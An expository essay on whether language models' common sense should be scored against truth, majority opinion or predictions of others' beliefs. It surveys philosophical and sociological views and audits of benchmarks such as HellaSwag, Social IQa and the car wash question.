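# What to Measure a Language Model's Common Sense Against: Truth, Majority Opinion, or Knowledge of What Others Believe

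## The question and the three possible standards

Common sense is the knowledge and judgement about everyday matters that people expect of any adult, such as that a dropped glass will probably break or that a shirt does not belong in a salad. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to give it to machines since the 1950s. They now test for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. A test needs a standard to score the answers against, and the choice is not obvious because a tester can ask a model three questions about the same statement: "Is this true?", "Do you agree with it?" and "Would most people agree with it?"

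Each question has its own standard for scoring answers. For "Is this so?", the standard is the truth. "Do you agree?" asks for the model's own view, which a tester can compare with the majority answer, the one given by at least half of the people asked. "Would most people agree?" asks for a prediction about other people, and the answer is right if it correctly predicts what most people think, even if they are mistaken.

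*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind between people and models. It covers 4,407 short statements, 2,046 people and 35 models. For each statement, people and models answered whether they agreed with it and whether most people would. Each person rated 50 statements, so each statement received about 23 human ratings on average.

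### Three cases

One of those statements is "A ball is round". It is true of most balls, nearly everybody would agree with it, and nearly everybody would expect others to agree. A model that says yes to all three questions is right each time, so the tester cannot tell which standard the model is good at meeting.

The belief that baby rattlesnakes are more dangerous than adult ones is a popular myth. *Are Baby Rattlesnakes More Dangerous than Adults?* reports a survey of 75 emergency workers and nurses in Southern California, 73 percent of whom believed it. The survey did not ask what they thought their colleagues believed, but people usually expect others to share what they take for ordinary knowledge. Their own confidence would have done little to warn them of the mistake. According to *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments*, when people choose between two answers, their confidence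 follows how many others choose the same answer, not whether the answer is accurate.

A well-informed model would reject the rattlesnake statement and correctly predict that most of these 75 people accept it. Its "no" would be right by the standard of truth but wrong by the standard of the majority answer.

For the last case, imagine an office of ten people who meet every Monday. Eight of them dislike the meeting, but all ten sit through it politely, so each of the eight concludes that most of their colleagues enjoy it. If asked, most of the office would say the meeting is not enjoyable, but most would also predict that a majority of their colleagues would call it enjoyable. That prediction is wrong, and a model that had learned only from what these people say aloud about one another would repeat the mistake. It is hard to see what could determine the truth about whether the meeting is enjoyable,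 apart from how the ten people feel about it.

Psychologists call this situation pluralistic ignorance, and it also occurs on a much larger scale than an office. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, cite a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, which found that 69 percent of people worldwide would give 1 percent of their income to help address climate change. People believed that only 43 percent would, so they mistook a large majority for a minority.

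The same reply can therefore get one mark under the truth standard and another under the majority standard. The majority and prediction standards both compare replies with what most people actually say, but the replies answer different questions. The office example also shows that people's guesses about what the majority thinks cannot replace a count of what people think.

### What the phrase has meant

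In *Common Sense*, the historian Sophia Rosenfeld (2011) separates two modern uses of the term. One refers to a basic human faculty, the ability to make elementary judgements about everyday matters from everyday experience. The other refers to the conclusions people draw with this faculty, "the truisms about which all sensible people agree", such as "Hot things can burn you" and "A leopard cannot change its spots". Anyone can check the first truism with a stove, but the second, as people normally use it, is a claim about human character, which has no equally simple test.

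The two uses suggest different standards. A faculty of judgement is worth having if it judges correctly, which suggests testing it against the truth, whereas a stock of shared truisms suggests counting how many people agree. For a long time few people had reason to worry about the difference. Inbar, Jablonka and colleagues recount in *Common sense, scientific images, and the aesthetic mode of knowing* (2025) that scientists in many fields trusted common sense as a guide to reality in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They gradually lost that trust as theories departed from intuition, in large part because of quantum mechanics.

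The usual definition of common sense, which appeals to "all sensible people", is also circular according to *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, the University of Pennsylvania's page for the research project that includes Nguyen and colleagues' work. The only way to know that people are sensible is by their common sense. The project instead surveys large numbers of people about what they believe and what they think others believe. It found that people overestimate how many others share religious beliefs, but that their guesses on technical topics are almost perfect on average.

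An early paper in artificial intelligence, John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), proposed a program called the advice taker. It would hold a list of premises in a formal logical language, draw immediate conclusions from them, and carry out any conclusion that was an instruction. A user could improve its behaviour by telling it things, with little knowledge of how it worked inside. By McCarthy's definition, a program has common sense if it works out unaided "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it already knows and what anyone tells it. This definition does not depend on other people's beliefs or, strictly, on whether the premises are true. An advice taker with the rattlesnake myth among its premises would satisfy it by deducing that the smaller snake is the one to avoid.

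The AI researcher Douglas Lenat and colleagues later emphasized what a program knows. *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition* quotes their description of common sense as what "an encyclopedia would assume the reader knew without being told", for instance that an object cannot be in two places at once. This definition again depends on other people, because an encyclopedia's editors leave out such things when they expect every reader to know them.

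### Knowledge and reasoning

McCarthy's definition is about commonsense reasoning and Lenat's is about commonsense knowledge. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, give an example that needs both. You see a six-foot person holding a two-foot person and hear that they are father and son. You can tell which is the father without asking. This takes the knowledge that fathers are older than their sons and that adults are bigger than small children, and the reasoning to combine those facts with what you see. The conclusion is plausible but could be wrong, and Davis and Marcus hold that this is true of almost all commonsense reasoning.

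One long tradition of AI research, which Davis (2017) surveys in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, separates knowledge from reasoning by design. Programmers write the knowledge as statements in a logical language, and an inference procedure draws conclusions from them. A language model keeps no such list of statements, so a tester has to separate the two through the choice of questions. Nguyen and colleagues had online raters sort their statements, and the raters classified 1,672 as knowledge ("Glasses break when they are dropped") and 2,735 as reasoning ("The sun is in the east, therefore it is morning"). But survey respondents only report whether they accept the finished sentence. One can accept a conclusion without being able to draw it, so even the reasoning items measure knowledge more than the ability McCarthy had in mind.

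The same raters sorted the statements into 1,602 facts, which someone could show to be correct or incorrect regardless of anyone's opinion, and 2,805 opinions. Truth is therefore hard to use as a standard for nearly two thirds of the collection, but a tester can still count how many people agree with each statement and check who predicted that number.

### Whose beliefs, and about what

A first-order belief is what someone thinks about the world, such as that balls are round or that the Monday meeting is boring. A second-order belief is what someone thinks other people think. Accurate second-order belief is called meta-knowledge. It is a weaker condition than common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

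It is disputed whether a language model has first-order beliefs in the sense that a person does, but the word is more than a loose metaphor. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. This description proved useful for highly capable models.

Both the majority standard and the prediction standard need a population whose answers serve as the reference. In the rattlesnake survey, that population is 75 emergency workers and nurses; herpetologists would presumably have produced a different majority. Nguyen and colleagues recruited their respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and almost all of them lived in the United States. Their prediction question refers only to "most people," so respondents must decide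 which people that means. A model that took the phrase to mean most of humanity would still have to match the view of a few thousand American online workers.

Benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for comparing models) usually check whether a model's answers are true by comparing them with an answer key, which lists the answers the benchmark's makers believe are correct. If the makers were wrong, or if a question has no single right answer, a model can lose marks for a correct answer.

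### How a model gives an answer

A language model has no stored "yes" or "no" for each statement. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next, and it normally produces its text by drawing tokens at random according to those probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues told each model to begin its reply with "yes" or "no". Where they could see the probabilities, they added up those of all the spellings of "yes", did the same for "no", threw away the rest and rescaled:

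p(yes) = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 on openings such as "As an AI model". Counting only these two answers, p(yes) is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80. The tester can treat the model as one respondent and take the likelier answer, here "yes", or treat it as a crowd and read 0.80 as 80 out of 100 silicon samples answering "yes". Silicon samples are imagined respondents whose answers come from the model's output probabilities.

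Some companies do not reveal these probabilities, so the tester has to estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Nguyen and colleagues asked Claude 3 and Mistral-Large 23 times per question, GPT-5 48 times and Gemini Pro 1.0 50 times. These estimates are less precise than the probabilities themselves. If the true probability is one half, an estimate from 23 answers will typically be off by about ten percentage points. An error of that size can flip a verdict when the true probability is near one half, but rarely when it is close to zero or one. For survey questions with fixed options, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) finds that reading probabilities directly and sampling repeatedly give closely matching results, but it does not extend the finding to open-ended answers. The tester must also decide how to handle models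 that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) reads the probability at the first token after the reasoning, whereas Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-5 to leave explanations out.

Both methods have weaknesses. Rescaling gives the same 0.80 whether "yes" and "no" together held nearly all of the probability or very little of it. That share can vary a great deal. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured how likely instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow requests) were to give a valid number when asked to choose one, and the probability ranged from 0.21 to almost 1 across the conditions it kept for one range of numbers. With sampling, instruction-tuned models tend to give the same answer repeatedly, even when they can accurately state in a single reply how human opinion divides, as *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions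 They Can Describe* (2026) reports. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) found a similar gap between what models can put into words and what their token probabilities yield. These problems matter little if the tester wants one yes or no per statement, but a lot if the tester wants to know how opinion divides across a crowd.

### The same model, ranked differently

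The score of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, depended on which question it was asked. Its own answers matched the human majority on 71.9 percent of Nguyen and colleagues' statements, which ranked it 25th of the 35 models. When asked to predict the majority answer to the same statements, it was correct on 79.6 percent, which ranked it 11th. The difference is about 340 statements. Nguyen and colleagues then combine the two figures into one score, which hides such gaps.

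Scoring the models against an answer key can change their ranking more drastically. OpenBookQA is a multiple-choice benchmark with questions about, for example, what a magnet attracts and how the headlights of an approaching car change. People get 91.7 percent of it right. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 96.6 percent, the second-best result among the 22 models for which Nguyen and colleagues found a score, but it came 23rd of 35 in agreement with the majority. OLMo-7B, a small open model, came 16th in agreement, ahead of GPT-4o, but got only 22.2 percent on OpenBookQA, less than the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four options. This comparison is looser than the one for GPT-5, because OpenBookQA uses different questions from the agreement test and accepts only a letter as an answer. OLMo-7B may have lost as many points to the answer format as to gaps in its knowledge.

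## Truth as the standard: benchmarks with an answer key

### The case for truth

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that everyone relies on principles that nobody can prove. People take for granted that the things they plainly see exist, that the events they clearly remember happened, and that the future will probably resemble the past. Any attempt to prove these principles would already rely on them. Reid's sceptical opponents trusted reasoning but doubted the senses. He replied that both faculties come from the same source, so anyone who suspects that one is defective has no good reason to trust the other. On this view, the principles of common sense are true, and a person who denies them is mistaken.

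The English philosopher G. E. Moore made a stronger claim in the essay "A Defence of Common Sense" (1925). He listed truisms he said he knew for certain, including that he was a human being and that his body had existed the day before. On the usual reading, Moore's argument compares degrees of certainty. To prove that nobody knows such things, a sceptic needs premises, and everyone is surer of having a body than of any premise the sceptic could offer. The argument doesn't depend on how many people hold a belief. Moore denied that common sense gives any reason to believe in God or an afterlife, though many of his contemporaries believed in both.

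Science, however, has overturned much that once seemed obvious. The philosopher A. N. Whitehead, whom Inbar and colleagues quote, wrote that it had discarded "every single feature of the original common-sense notion". What people expect of moving objects before they study physics, which psychologists call naive physics, contains plenty of errors. For example, many people think that a ball rolling out of a curved tube will keep curving, when it goes straight.

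Moore's truisms survive this. Whitehead's full claim is that common sense can no longer serve as the basis for interpreting the universe. Physics has changed the accepted account of what a mantelpiece consists of, but not whether Moore's mantelpiece was nearer to him than his bookcase. Moore had left room for such changes by separating the truth of a statement from its analysis. He was certain that "Here is my hand" was true, but he thought nobody had an analysis of it that was close to certain. Physics refuted general theories about how things move and what they are, but few beliefs about particular everyday facts.

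A tester who takes truth as the standard can therefore draw on a large stock of everyday facts, but has to check whether general beliefs are true instead of counting the people who hold them. TruthfulQA does this with popular misconceptions. Moore's list would make a poor test because any capable model would accept nearly all of it, and because "I am a human being" is false when the speaker is a language model.

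There is also a practical case for using truth as the standard, because objects behave the same way regardless of what people believe about them. A kitchen robot that pours water on burning oil will spread the fire, even if most people would have done the same. When someone follows a chatbot's advice about a ladder or a fuse box, the result likewise depends on whether the advice is correct.

### How a benchmark produces a score

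The makers of a commonsense benchmark usually write questions with a few possible answers each, or pay people online to write them. They then have people choose the best answer or confirm the intended one, and use the result as a fixed answer key. They measure a model's accuracy, the share of questions where its answer matches the key.

Four benchmarks from 2019 and 2020 became especially popular. The descriptions in this table follow *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* by Gevers and Daelemans (2026).

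| Benchmark | What the model has to choose | Options | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (2019) | What an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to | 2 | 50% |
| HellaSwag (2019) | The plausible continuation of an everyday scene | 4 | 25% |
| Social IQa (2019) | A likely motive, reaction or consequence in a social situation | 3 | 33% |
| Physical IQA (2020) | The way of using everyday objects that would work | 2 | 50% |

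WinoGrande is a large successor to the Winograd Schema Challenge. In a typical question from the older test, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the model has to decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer.

One item in the paper that introduced the *HellaSwag* benchmark (2019) begins with a bearded man who talks to the camera and makes faces. In the correct ending, he holds up a razor and starts to shave. In one wrong ending, he eats on a ladder while still talking. According to *What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's makers took the scenes and their real endings from existing texts, including how-to articles, and used an early GPT model to write the wrong endings. They then kept the wrong endings that a language model rated as plausible but that people would find absurd.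 People scored about 95 percent on the resulting test, while the best models of 2019 scored less than 50.

There are two common ways to get an answer out of a model. The tester can show it all the options and ask for the number of the best one. Or the tester can attach each option to the question in turn and compute how probable the model finds the text:

score = (1/n) × Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens)

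Here the sum runs over all n tokens. Suppose the four endings of a scene score −2.9, −3.4, −3.1 and −2.2. The last ending has the highest score, so the tester records it as the model's answer, although the model never stated one. This method suits small models that have trouble following instructions, but the choice of method affects the score. Qwen-2.5 32B, an open model from 2024, got 92 percent on HellaSwag when Chizhov and colleagues asked it for the number of an ending, and 84 percent when they compared probabilities.

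A score of 92 percent for a medium-sized model of 2024 leaves little room for the much stronger models of 2026 to score higher. On Social IQa, too, the best models do nearly as well as people. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) gave 125 Social IQa questions to people and to nine models. People matched the answer key 89.1 percent of the time, and the two best models, both from the open Yi family, matched it 87.0 percent of the time. When scores are this high, even a few percent of errors in the key start to matter, because a model can reach 100 percent only by repeating them.

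### Who decides what is correct

The "correct" answers in these keys often come from the judgments of a few people. For each Social IQa question, the makers asked five people and took the majority answer. For CommonsenseQA, a similar benchmark with five options per question, one person wrote the question and a second approved it. Neither procedure checks the answers against anything except people's opinions. The makers assume that ordinary people know the truth about everyday matters, which is often reasonable.

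Five people are also too few to establish what most people would say when opinion is divided. Suppose 60 percent of a population would choose answer A and 40 percent answer B. The probability that at least three of five randomly chosen people pick A is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

Nearly a third of such questions would therefore have B in the key. If 70 percent favour A, the figure is still 16 percent, and it falls below 1 percent only when about 90 percent do. Such a key is reliable for questions on which nearly everybody agrees.

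Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, took 2,000 sentences from ComVE, a benchmark that pairs plausible sentences such as "He drinks milk" with implausible ones such as "He drinks apple". Five online workers judged each sentence without seeing its pair. All five agreed on 1,249 sentences, while 497 split them four to one and 254 split them three to two. For about one sentence in eight, then, a single changed vote would have reversed the result.

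The disagreement affects a model's score. Kejriwal and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each group. Judged by the new majority votes, it was right on 95 percent of the unanimous sentences, 90 percent of the four-to-one sentences and 70 percent of the three-to-two sentences. Judged by the benchmark's original key, it was right on 95, 86 and 76 percent. When the groups are weighted by size, ChatGPT's overall score is almost the same under both keys, a little over 90 percent, so a stable overall score can hide a good deal of disagreement about which answers are correct.

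A second experiment suggests that little of the disagreement among raters arises because some say "plausible" more readily than others. Six raters, all researchers or doctoral students, answered questions about camping, bad weather, a holiday abroad and a visit to the dentist. In the true-or-false version, with "false" scored as 0 and "true" as 1, the standard deviation of the raters' average answers was only 0.02 to 0.05, while Kejriwal and colleagues' measure of all unwanted variation was 0.33 to 0.35. The raters were about equally willing to say "true" but disagreed about particular questions. When each rater in turn took the test, with the majority of the other five as the key, most scored above 85 percent. The margins of error were about 3 to 5 points, so two models whose scores differ by that much may be equally good.

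Palta and colleagues looked for questions where the answer key is doubtful. They took 125 questions from Social IQa and 125 from CommonsenseQA and asked people to rate each answer from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"), with no rater seeing more than one answer to the same question. In 22.4 percent of the questions from each benchmark, the answer with the highest average rating was not the one in the key. In one of these, Ash has made up for failing a test by retaking it, and the question is how Ash will feel. On average, raters gave "proud" 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the keyed answer. It is hard to see what fact about Ash could make any of the three wrong.

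Not all of these are errors in the key. With only five ratings per answer, two close averages can switch order by chance. When Palta and colleagues showed new people the whole question with all its answers, the majority choice matched the key more than 87 percent of the time. Still, a manual check found that the doubtful questions were ambiguous or badly matched to their answers much more often than the others were. On Social IQa, GPT-4 matched the key on 89.9 percent of the unproblematic questions but 53.8 percent of the doubtful ones. People's scores also dropped, from 94.4 to 71.2 percent.

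Such problems seem to be more common in tests of common sense than in tests of academic knowledge. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), an AI classifier flagged unclear questions or options in 18.4 percent of CommonsenseQA, compared with 2.8 percent of MMLU, a benchmark of questions on school and university subjects. The flagged items are candidates for human review, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

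People disagree with answer keys most when the questions are about other people. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) recruited 117 people to answer 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks, most of them about social life, morality or humour. On average, their answers matched the keys 69.7 percent of the time. When they judged whether remarks were supportive, agreement was 45 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The key labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

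Part of the gap may come from how Ying and colleagues asked the questions. Their participants rated each option on a slider from 0 to 100 and did not have to choose one, and a question can have a clear best answer among three options even when none is clearly right or wrong. Agreement with the Social IQa key was 68 percent in their study and 89.1 percent in Palta and colleagues' study, where people picked a single answer.

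### When the key is right and the question is bad

A test can have an accurate key and still be flawed. Chizhov and colleagues had the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet check all 10,042 questions in the public part of HellaSwag. The model rated the key's answer as plausible in 96.3 percent of them, but it also rated at least one other answer as just as good in 21.1 percent and marked the opening prompt as ungrammatical in nearly 40 percent. These figures come from one model, and a stricter standard for "just as good" would lower the 21.1 percent figure.

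Chizhov and colleagues got a more telling result without using a judge. When they removed the description of the scene and gave models only the possible endings, 68 percent of the models' choices stayed the same on average. The wrong endings explain much of this, because Claude found at least one nonsensical wrong ending in 84.5 percent of the questions but a nonsensical correct ending in only 1.5 percent. A model can therefore often find the correct ending by picking the sentence that reads best. Even on the questions where Claude judged all four endings to be bad, two models with about 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) picked the ending in the answer key 70 to 83 percent of the time.

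A model that succeeds in this way may fail when the question changes. *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) tests 41 models on 11,200 altered HellaSwag-style questions in English and Chinese and finds the models "far from robust".

### What the scores predict

If a benchmark measures common sense, a model that does well on it should also do well on other tasks that need common sense. Gevers and Daelemans checked this with 23 open models from 2022 to 2024, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran the models on the four benchmarks in the table, on a repaired version of each, and on eight other tasks. The other tasks included working out what a character with outdated information believes, recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests, and keeping track of objects in a short story (TRIP).

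A model's rank on the benchmarks only weakly predicted its rank on the eight tasks. Gevers and Daelemans ranked the models on each benchmark and task, then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over the tasks, the correlation was 0.38 for Physical IQA, 0.34 for WinoGrande and HellaSwag, and 0.28 for Social IQa. A model's rank typically differed by about six places between a benchmark and a task. On average, no more than about one model was in the top three on both.

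The false-belief task and TRIP were exceptions, because the commonsense scores clearly improved predictions about models from a family that Gevers and Daelemans had left out of the analysis. Even for these two tasks, general ability may explain much of the link with commonsense scores. None of the individual correlations was statistically significant once Gevers and Daelemans allowed for a model's size, its family and its results on tests of grammar, mathematics and science. The benchmarks also did not predict best in their own subjects, which they should have done if Social IQa measured social understanding and Physical IQA measured an understanding of objects.

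Repairing the benchmarks did not make their scores better predictors. GoldenSwag, which keeps about 1,500 of HellaSwag's 10,000 questions, ranks the models almost exactly as the original does, and the repaired versions of Social IQa and Physical IQA also change the ranking little. WinoWhat, for which Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded every question in the public WinoGrande test set, changes it more, but its correlation with the false-belief task is 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. Errors in the answer keys are therefore unlikely to be the main reason the scores predict so little.

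The study's limits weaken the case against the benchmarks. Some of the eight tasks are very small. The smallest has 31 questions, so a model's accuracy on it has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, and noise like that weakens any correlation. Twenty-three models are also few for an analysis with so many controls. The results give good reason to doubt that a high Social IQa score means good social judgement in general, but they are weaker evidence that the benchmarks measure nothing useful.

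### The car wash question

In February 2026 a question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that Opper, a company whose software connects users to many models, tested 53 of them on this question. On a single attempt, 11 models answered "drive". Over ten attempts each, five models answered "drive" every time and 33 never did. The typical wrong answer was to walk because it is efficient and good for the environment.

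Opper also used a polling platform to ask 10,000 people the question with the same two options, and 71.5 percent said "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better.

This question is an unusually clear everyday case for using truth as the standard, because the answer follows from the person's goal and the fact that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. The majority happens to be right here, but "walk" would still be wrong if 60 percent had chosen it. If five people drawn at random from this crowd had decided the answer, there would have been a 14 percent chance of a majority for "walk", and the benchmark would then have marked every model that said "drive" as wrong. Careful annotators would presumably do better than people who were tapping one of two buttons.

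The car wash question also shows that a right answer gets the same mark from an answer key whether the reasoning behind it is good or bad. Perplexity's Sonar model answered "drive" on its first attempt because walking burns calories that have to be replaced with food, and producing food pollutes. In Wunderlich's ten further attempts, its output contained much the same argument but the answer was "walk" every time.

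*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem systematically. A model might answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car must be there, or because it tends to answer "drive" to questions of this sort. To tell these apart, the tester needs a second question where the car is not needed, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that has understood the situation changes its answer to "walk".

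In one experiment they varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly from seven open models. The correct answer is "drive" at every distance. But in all seven models the preference for walking faded with distance, much as it did when the destination was a coffee shop. Six switched to "drive" only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive" at every distance and would have received full marks on an ordinary benchmark, but apparently this was because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, even for getting coffee 10 metres away.

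Li and colleagues then built 100 pairs of everyday questions. The two questions in a pair differ by a few words that change the right answer. In one pair "couch" becomes "lamp", and a person can carry a lamp. The more laborious option, such as driving, is right in one version and unnecessary in the other. They score a model by

paired accuracy = ½ × [P(laborious option when necessary) + 1 − P(laborious option when unnecessary)]

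A model that always chose the laborious option would score 100 percent on an ordinary test made up only of cases where that option is necessary, but 50 percent here. The table gives results, as of July 2026, for four of the ten models tested and for the human raters who helped select the questions.

| | Laborious option when necessary | Laborious option when unnecessary | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
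| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 93.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 would come first on an ordinary test, with four of the ten models tested nearly level with it, but it comes fourth by paired accuracy. All ten models made more mistakes by taking unnecessary precautions than by missing necessary ones. Questions like the original, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. When the laborious option was necessary, the models chose it 73 percent of the time on these questions, compared with 92 to 100 percent on other kinds. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose "drive" 46 percent of the time on average.

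Li and colleagues also relied on people to certify what was true, even for these questions. They kept a question only if at least four of five raters agreed on the answer. This high threshold makes it less likely that the answer key depends on who happened to be rating.

Results are mixed on whether better instructions solve the problem. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question in several ways, 20 times each. Without added instructions, it never answered "drive". When instructed to set out the situation, task, action and result first, it answered "drive" 85 percent of the time. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was correct 100 times out of 100 with the same instructions, but between 0 and 30 percent of the time when they were part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use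 in products.

Li and colleagues tried three other kinds of instruction on four models, and paired accuracy rose reliably in only one of the twelve combinations, by a small amount. An instruction can raise a model's score on the car wash question just by making the model more cautious about everything, and a test without a paired question can't detect this. Greater caution probably doesn't fully explain Claude Sonnet 4.6's result, since all 100 of its answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

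The models usually have the knowledge they need. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. Each request surrounds the flaw with numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing out the flaw and declining to go along with the plan in 54.8 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 percent. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers selected requests that had tripped up a model. Some models noticed the flaw and carried on regardless. When the researchers asked about the underlying fact without the distracting task, those models often got it right.

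A model can correctly answer "yes" to "Does a car have to be at the car wash to be washed there?" and still tell someone who wants their car washed to walk there. To test whether the model uses this knowledge, a benchmark has to ask for a decision that depends on it.

### Statements without a plain truth value

Much of common sense is less clear-cut than whether a car is at the car wash. Generics, for example, are general statements without a word like "all" or "most". People accept "Ducks lay eggs", although only adult females do, and reject "Ducks are female", although more ducks are female than lay eggs. So no simple percentage threshold makes a generic true, and philosophers and linguists still disagree about what does. "A ball is round" is also a generic, and a model that answers "no" because of rugby balls has found a real exception. Marking that answer wrong holds the model to the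 way people normally read such sentences.

Proverbs are even harder to label true or false. "Many hands make light work" and "Too many cooks spoil the broth" seem to contradict each other, yet a sensible person can accept both and use whichever fits the occasion. A tester could ask what a proverb means or when it applies, but "Is this true?" has no correct answer unless the question also specifies an occasion.

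Norms raise a different difficulty. Ying and colleagues hold that judgements about what is morally permissible, socially appropriate or funny have no standard of correctness, so a fixed answer key is the wrong tool for them. Many philosophers think that some moral statements are true. Even if they are right, a benchmark's makers need a way to find out which ones, and they can't settle a moral disagreement by checking what happens, as they could with the car wash question.

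A tester can turn some norms into factual claims by naming a place. "Guests should take off their shoes" is a rule that a model can accept or reject, whereas "In Japan, people expect guests to take off their shoes" is a true statement about Japan. But its truth depends on what people in Japan expect, so anyone checking the answer key would have to ask them.

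## Agreement with the majority as the standard

Some social scientists think most of common sense consists of whatever the members of a group hold in common, like the Japanese rule about taking off shoes indoors. If they are right, counting people's answers measures common sense directly and is not just a substitute for finding the truth.

### Common sense as what a group shares

The sociologist Alfred Schutz argued in a 1953 essay that people get only a small part of their everyday knowledge from their own experience and learn most of it from parents, teachers and friends. Someone who posts a letter relies on unknown postal workers to do what such workers typically do, and the workers rely on the sender to have written the address in the usual way. Each also assumes that the other would see things in much the same way if they changed places. Cooperation between strangers depends on these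 assumptions, which hardly anyone checks.

Berger and Luckmann built on Schutz's work in *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), which argues that sociologists should study "whatever passes for 'knowledge' in a society", whether or not it is valid. For example, most people in some societies believe that adults have free will and infants do not. Berger and Luckmann leave it to philosophers to ask whether this is correct, and want sociologists to ask why one society came to take it for granted and another did not. They add that sociologists can never drop the quotation marks around "knowledge", because sociological methods cannot separate valid claims from invalid ones. Their book therefore gives a tester a reason to record what a society accepts, but no reason to think that it is true.

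In *El sentido común como sistema cultural*, the Spanish translation of "Common Sense as a Cultural System" (1975), the anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1994) stresses how much common sense differs between peoples. Some of his examples come from E. E. Evans-Pritchard's fieldwork among the Zande of Central Africa. A Zande boy hurt his foot on a tree root, and when the wound festered, he blamed witchcraft. When Evans-Pritchard told him he had been careless, the boy answered that he had been watching the path and that cuts normally heal fast. Geertz points out that the boy reasoned from truisms an English child would share, and brought in witchcraft only where they failed to explain what had happened. Zande potters reasoned the same way. A skilled potter blamed witchcraft when his pot cracked despite every precaution, but he blamed himself if he found a stone in the broken pieces.

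The Zande potter's precautions included removing stones from the clay and abstaining from sex the night before. Stones do make pots crack and abstinence makes no difference, but the potter found both precautions equally obvious. Most Zande potters would presumably have endorsed both rules, so under the majority standard a model would have to accept both.

Geertz grants that nobody in their right mind doubts that rain is wet, but he notes that some people doubt that one should take shelter from it, because they think braving the weather builds character. We say that people lack common sense when they go out under a dark sky without an umbrella, not when they fail to grasp that water is wet. On this account, the term mostly refers to practical judgement, where groups differ. So a single answer key for such judgements cannot serve every group, although a tester could still write one for facts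 such as the wetness of rain.

The sociologist Siegwart Lindenberg defined common sense by its function, as whatever lets the members of a group deal with one another. Nguyen and colleagues base their survey on a similar functional analysis. People need a body of shared knowledge about ordinary life to interact meaningfully, so the researchers ask respondents whether they agree with a statement. People must also be able to appeal to that knowledge and get a fitting response, so the researchers ask respondents whether they think others agree.

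### What a tester gains

The majority standard suits the opinions in Nguyen and colleagues' collection, such as "Never go on trips with anyone you do not love", because nobody has to decide beforehand whether they are correct. The researchers write that "what is 'true' is entirely determined by what people articulate as true". They put the first "true" in quotation marks, a practice Berger and Luckmann thought sociologists could not do without.

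People and models also do the same task, so a tester can give both a consensus score, which is the share of statements on which a respondent's own answer matches the majority answer. Benchmarks usually report a single figure for human performance, which hides how much people differ. Because each person gets a consensus score, a tester can work out what share of people a model outscores.

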